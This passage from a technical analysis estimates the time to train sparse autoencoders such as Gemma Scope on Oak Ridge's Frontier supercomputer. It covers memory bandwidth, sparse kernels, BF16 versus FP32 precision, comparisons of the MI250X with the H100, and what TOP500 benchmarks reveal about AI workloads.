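The copying time uses Papatheodore's measured 25.6 GB/s between the processor and a die, about 71% of the nominal speed. When all eight dies copy the batch at once, the limit is the processor's own memory, which reached 82 to 90% of its 205 GB/s peak in Papatheodore's measurements. A program can copy the next batch while the GPUs work on the current one, which would remove this row from the total. Lieberum and colleagues' rule for this overlap is to split the batch over just enough chips that copying takes slightly less time than the training step. On a Frontier node, the copy takes 2.7 ms of a 29 ms step, so the batch doesn't need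 to be split.

Papatheodore measured a bandwidth of 145 GB/s between the two dies of a module, but only 37.6 GB/s between dies with a single link. The table assumes the slowest links. Splitting the batch instead of the latents would be much slower, because combining the gradients at 37.6 GB/s would take about 175 ms per step, longer than a single die needs for all the multiplications.

Adding more nodes helps little, because at about 30 dies, copying the batch and adding up reconstructions would take as long as the multiplications. A 16,384-latent autoencoder reaches that point on a single node, where its multiplications take only 2.5 ms. Splitting the batch, as Lieberum and colleagues did at this width, would require a gradient exchange of about 22 ms on Frontier. It would be better to train a separate narrow autoencoder on each of the node's eight dies, with no exchange. All eight could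 use the same activations with different sparsity penalties, as a suite like Gemma Scope requires anyway.

### Small batches and wide autoencoders

The time for the multiplications is proportional to the batch size, but the time for the parameter update is not. On a Frontier die, the update and the two decoder passes take as long as the multiplications at a batch of about 550 activations. This batch size does not depend on the autoencoder's width, because widening it increases the arithmetic and the updating by the same factor.

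Sparse kernels replace most of the arithmetic with memory traffic. To rebuild one activation from 100 active latents, the program fetches 100 decoder columns of 3,584 numbers, or 1.4 MB. For a batch of 4,096, that is 5.9 GB, which takes about 4.5 ms. The dense multiplication takes 27 ms, so the sparse decoder pass is only six times faster, even though it does 1,300 times less arithmetic. The backward pass then fetches the columns again and writes gradients into scattered rows and columns, for a total of about 35 GB per step.

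The next table gives the total time across all the dies involved, excluding data exchange between them. The sparse rows assume 100 active latents per token.

| Autoencoder and batch | Multiplications | Parameter update | Gathering and scattering | Share spent on multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131K latents, dense, 4,096 | 161 ms | 22 ms | none | 85% |
| 131K latents, dense, 256 | 10 ms | 22 ms | none | 31% |
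| 131K latents, sparse, 4,096 | 27 ms | 22 ms | 27 ms | 33% |
| 1M latents, sparse, 4,096 | 214 ms | 174 ms | 27 ms | 48% |
| 1M latents, sparse, 131,072 | 6,900 ms | 174 ms | 870 ms | 78% |

For the 131K-wide autoencoder, sparse kernels cut the arithmetic by a factor of nearly six but the estimated time by a factor of only 2.3. At a million latents, gathering columns no longer matters much, because the time it takes depends on the number of active latents, not the width. The parameter update becomes significant instead. Large batches, like the 131,072 that Gao and colleagues used, spread each update over more activations, so it adds almost no time per activation. The exchange of TopK candidates between dies, which the table omits, adds further time.

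Gemma Scope sets Adam's first averaging constant (β1) to zero, which would allow a shortcut for wide autoencoders with sparse kernels. A latent that is inactive across the whole batch has a zero gradient, so Adam leaves its weights unchanged and only shrinks its running average of squared gradients by a known factor, which the program can apply later. With 16.8 million latents, 128 active per token and a batch of 4,096 tokens, at most about 3% of the latents would need an update at each step. Adam's usual settings do not allow this, because the running average of past gradients keeps moving the weights even when the current gradient is zero.

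### BF16 or FP32

These times assume BF16 multiplication. In FP32, the multiplications on one die would take about 640 ms, and memory traffic would hardly affect the step time. A team can use BF16 only if the autoencoder still trains well with it.

The most direct evidence comes from *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), which trained autoencoders and transcoders on all 18 layers of Gemma 1 2B, each on about 150 million tokens. Keeping the weights in BF16 and the biases in FP32 gave the best results, with fewer dead latents and a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than using FP32 throughout. This goes further than only multiplying in BF16, because the stored weights were also in 16 bits.

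The result may not carry over to Gemma Scope's settings because of how BF16 rounds. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes the format as having an 8-bit exponent and a 7-bit mantissa, which holds the digits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart near 1 and about 0.00012 apart near 0.02, and an update smaller than half the gap is lost to rounding. Adam typically moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, which was 0.001 in the Gemma 1 experiments, so updates are lost only for parameters above about 0.5. Decoder weights are far smaller, typically about 0.02, but offsets can be larger, which would explain why keeping the offsets in FP32 helped.

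Gemma Scope's learning rate was 0.00007. If the weights were stored in BF16, an average step at that rate would still change a typical decoder weight of 0.017, but weights above about 0.03 would round back to their old values. Latents that rarely activate can take much larger steps under Adam, so rounding would not affect all latents equally. Nobody has published a test of 16-bit weights at this learning rate. Keeping the weights and Adam's running averages in FP32 and multiplying in BF16 is safer, though it saves no memory. Gemma Scope almost certainly did this.

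*Feature Hedging* (2025) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with FP32 weights that the software converted to BF16 during training. *Aligned Training* (2026) used FP32 for the smaller Pythia 160M and BF16 for Gemma 2 2B. Neither paper was designed to compare the formats, so they show only that BF16 is usable at up to about 65,536 latents.

FP16 runs at the same speed as BF16 on Frontier, but it is a poor substitute. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* cites evidence that training language models in FP16 is highly unstable, even with the loss rescaling meant to prevent this. The paper also finds that BF16 training can become unstable. Autoencoders have only one hidden layer, so errors have fewer layers in which to build up, but there are no public tests of very wide autoencoders.

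### Frontier's GPU against an Nvidia H100

AMD designed the MI250X with FP64 in mind. According to Smith and James, its peak FP64 matrix speed is 95.7 TFLOP/s, 8.3 times the 11.5 TFLOP/s of its predecessor, the MI100. BF16 speed rose by a factor of 4.2, to 383 TFLOP/s, and FP16 speed by a factor of 2.1. Peak BF16 speed is therefore four times peak FP64 speed on the MI250X, down from eight times on the MI100.

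Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a different balance. The table compares AMD's figures with Nvidia's nominal peaks for the fastest version of the H100, leaving out the doubling that Nvidia quotes for matrices with many zeros.

| Per GPU | AMD MI250X (two dies) | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 matrix peak | 95.7 TFLOP/s | 67 TFLOP/s |
| FP32 peak | 95.7 TFLOP/s | 67 TFLOP/s |
| TF32 matrix peak | not listed | 494 TFLOP/s |
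| BF16 matrix peak | 383 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Machine balance, FP32 | 30 FLOP per byte | 20 FLOP per byte |
| Machine balance, BF16 | 120 FLOP per byte | 295 FLOP per byte |

In true FP32, the MI250X is 1.4 times faster than the H100 because its matrix cores, built for FP64, also speed up FP32, while the H100 has to use its ordinary vector units. In BF16, the H100 is 2.6 times faster.

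TF32 makes comparisons of "FP32" speed unreliable. *Mixed Precision Training of Neural ODEs* (2025) explains that Nvidia's matrix units round FP32 inputs to 10-bit mantissas, keep the 8-bit exponent, and add up the products in FP32. The program still looks like an FP32 program, but it could run five times slower per GPU when moved from an H100 to Frontier, because the MI250X would do the full FP32 multiplication. Using BF16 on Frontier recovers most of the speed but keeps three fewer bits of precision than TF32.

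The H100's advantage is smaller for a whole training step, because the two GPUs have nearly the same memory bandwidth. Under the same assumptions, the Gemma Scope step would take about 45 ms on one H100 and 95 ms on one MI250X, or 2.1 times as long. The multiplications take as long as the parameter update at a batch size of about 1,400 on an H100, compared with 550 on a Frontier die.

Machine balance also determines when sparse kernels are worth using. Gathering K decoder columns is faster than the dense multiplication when

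K < M × bandwidth / (2 × FLOP/s)

The formula gives a crossover at about 120 active latents per token for the transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer that Draye and colleagues trained on H100s. They measured it at about 100. For a 131K-wide autoencoder, the formula gives about 590 on a Frontier die and about 240 on an H100. Frontier's slower BF16 arithmetic makes sparse kernels useful for denser autoencoders than on an H100.

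Ordinary research code runs much slower than these estimates. The *Aligned Training* runs took about 13 minutes on one H100 for 50 million tokens at a batch size of 2,048, or 32 ms per step. If that timing refers to the widest autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, the training arithmetic used 12% of the GPU's peak, and the estimate for such a step is about 9 ms. Running the language model may account for much of the extra time, but a run with that overhead on Frontier would still be closer to the slow end of the conversion band.

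Oak Ridge's newest machine, Lux, has a much higher ratio of low-precision to FP64 speed than Frontier. It has over 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs in over 500 nodes, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives its speed as 317 PFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) in FP64 and 20 EFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s) in FP8, an 8-bit format. If BF16 runs at half the FP8 speed, as is usual, Lux would reach 10 EFLOP/s in BF16, which is two-thirds of Frontier's BF16 peak, with 15% of Frontier's FP64 peak and about a twentieth of its nodes.

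One Lux node would then do the work of about 13 Frontier nodes, and all of Gemma Scope would take about 1,750 Lux node-hours at 50% utilisation. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, half reserved for the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for using AI in science.

### What the supercomputer benchmarks measure

The claim that exascale machines suit FP64 work comes largely from High Performance Linpack (HPL), the benchmark that the TOP500 list uses to rank supercomputers. HPL solves a very large system of linear equations in FP64, and almost all of its work is multiplying large dense matrices. The autoencoder's encoder does the same kind of work in BF16, a format one quarter as wide.

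HPL-MxP solves the same type of problem but does most of the arithmetic in lower precision, then refines the answer until it is as accurate as an FP64 solution. Of the three benchmarks, it is the closest to the encoder's multiplication. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* describes it as approximating the mathematics of AI training.

The High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark uses a conjugate gradient method (insideHPC, *TOP500*, 2025) to solve sparse linear systems, in which most entries of the matrix are zero. It stores only the non-zero entries and their positions. For each non-zero entry, it reads an 8-byte value and a 4-byte position and does one multiplication and one addition, or a sixth of a FLOP per byte. HPCG therefore measures memory speed more than arithmetic speed.

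Decode is the part of a language model's work that most resembles HPCG, with 1 FLOP per byte for a single sequence, although HPCG has no equivalent of batching. In the autoencoder's training step, the Adam update and gathering decoder columns are in the same range, at about half a FLOP per byte.

The scores below are from the June 2026 list, as given by TOP500 (2026) and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). By November, TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the ten fastest machines.

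| Machine | HPL, PFLOP/s | HPL as share of listed peak | HPL-MxP, PFLOP/s | HPCG, PFLOP/s | HPCG as share of listed peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (Shenzhen) | 2,198 | 80% | 7,920 | 22.0 | 0.8% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 64% | 16,700 | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 66% | 11,400 | 14.1 | 0.7% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 51% | 11,600 | 5.6 | 0.3% |

HPL is a poor guide to a machine's speed on autoencoders. LineShine, a Chinese system that has CPUs but no GPUs, leads HPL by more than 20% but comes fourth on HPL-MxP, with less than half of El Capitan's score. TOP500 attributes the low HPL-MxP score to LineShine's lack of dedicated low-precision hardware. Aurora is the slowest of the four on HPL but the second fastest on HPL-MxP.

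Frontier's HPL-MxP score is 8.4 times its HPL score, although its 16-bit matrix peak is only four times its FP64 matrix peak. If the HPL-MxP run used all 9,856 nodes, each reached about 1,160 TFLOP/s, or 75% of the 16-bit peak. The HPL score is 137 TFLOP/s per node, or 36% of the FP64 matrix peak. The table shows 66% because it uses TOP500's listed peak of about 209 TFLOP/s per node, which is lower than the matrix peak and close to the speed of the vector units.

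The 75% figure is the best evidence that Frontier's GPUs can multiply large dense matrices at close to their 16-bit peak. It comes from a benchmark that specialists tune for a ranking, and it includes the time for exchanging data across the whole machine, which an autoencoder on one node does not need to do.

The same calculation for Aurora casts doubt on the earlier estimate that one of its node-hours is worth nearly three of Frontier's. Dividing 11.6 EFLOP/s by 10,624 nodes gives about 1,090 TFLOP/s per node, slightly less than Frontier and only a quarter of Aurora's estimated BF16 peak of 4,400 TFLOP/s. The figure would be higher if the benchmark ran on only part of the machine, but the earlier estimate relies on peak speeds that this benchmark does not confirm. Counting the two machines' node-hours as equal would be more cautious.

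On HPCG, a benchmark limited by memory bandwidth, Frontier reaches 0.7% of its listed peak, and the other machines reach similar or lower shares. Frontier's 9,856 nodes have a combined peak memory bandwidth of about 126 PB/s, so HPCG does 0.11 FLOP per byte, two-thirds of the method's limit of one-sixth. These low scores are weak evidence about FP64 design, because a GPU built for AI would also be slow on this kind of work. An H100 has about the same memory bandwidth as an MI250X.

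HPL-MxP is a benchmark rather than a training run. A search found no published autoencoder runs on Frontier, so the estimated 53% for a full node remains untested there.
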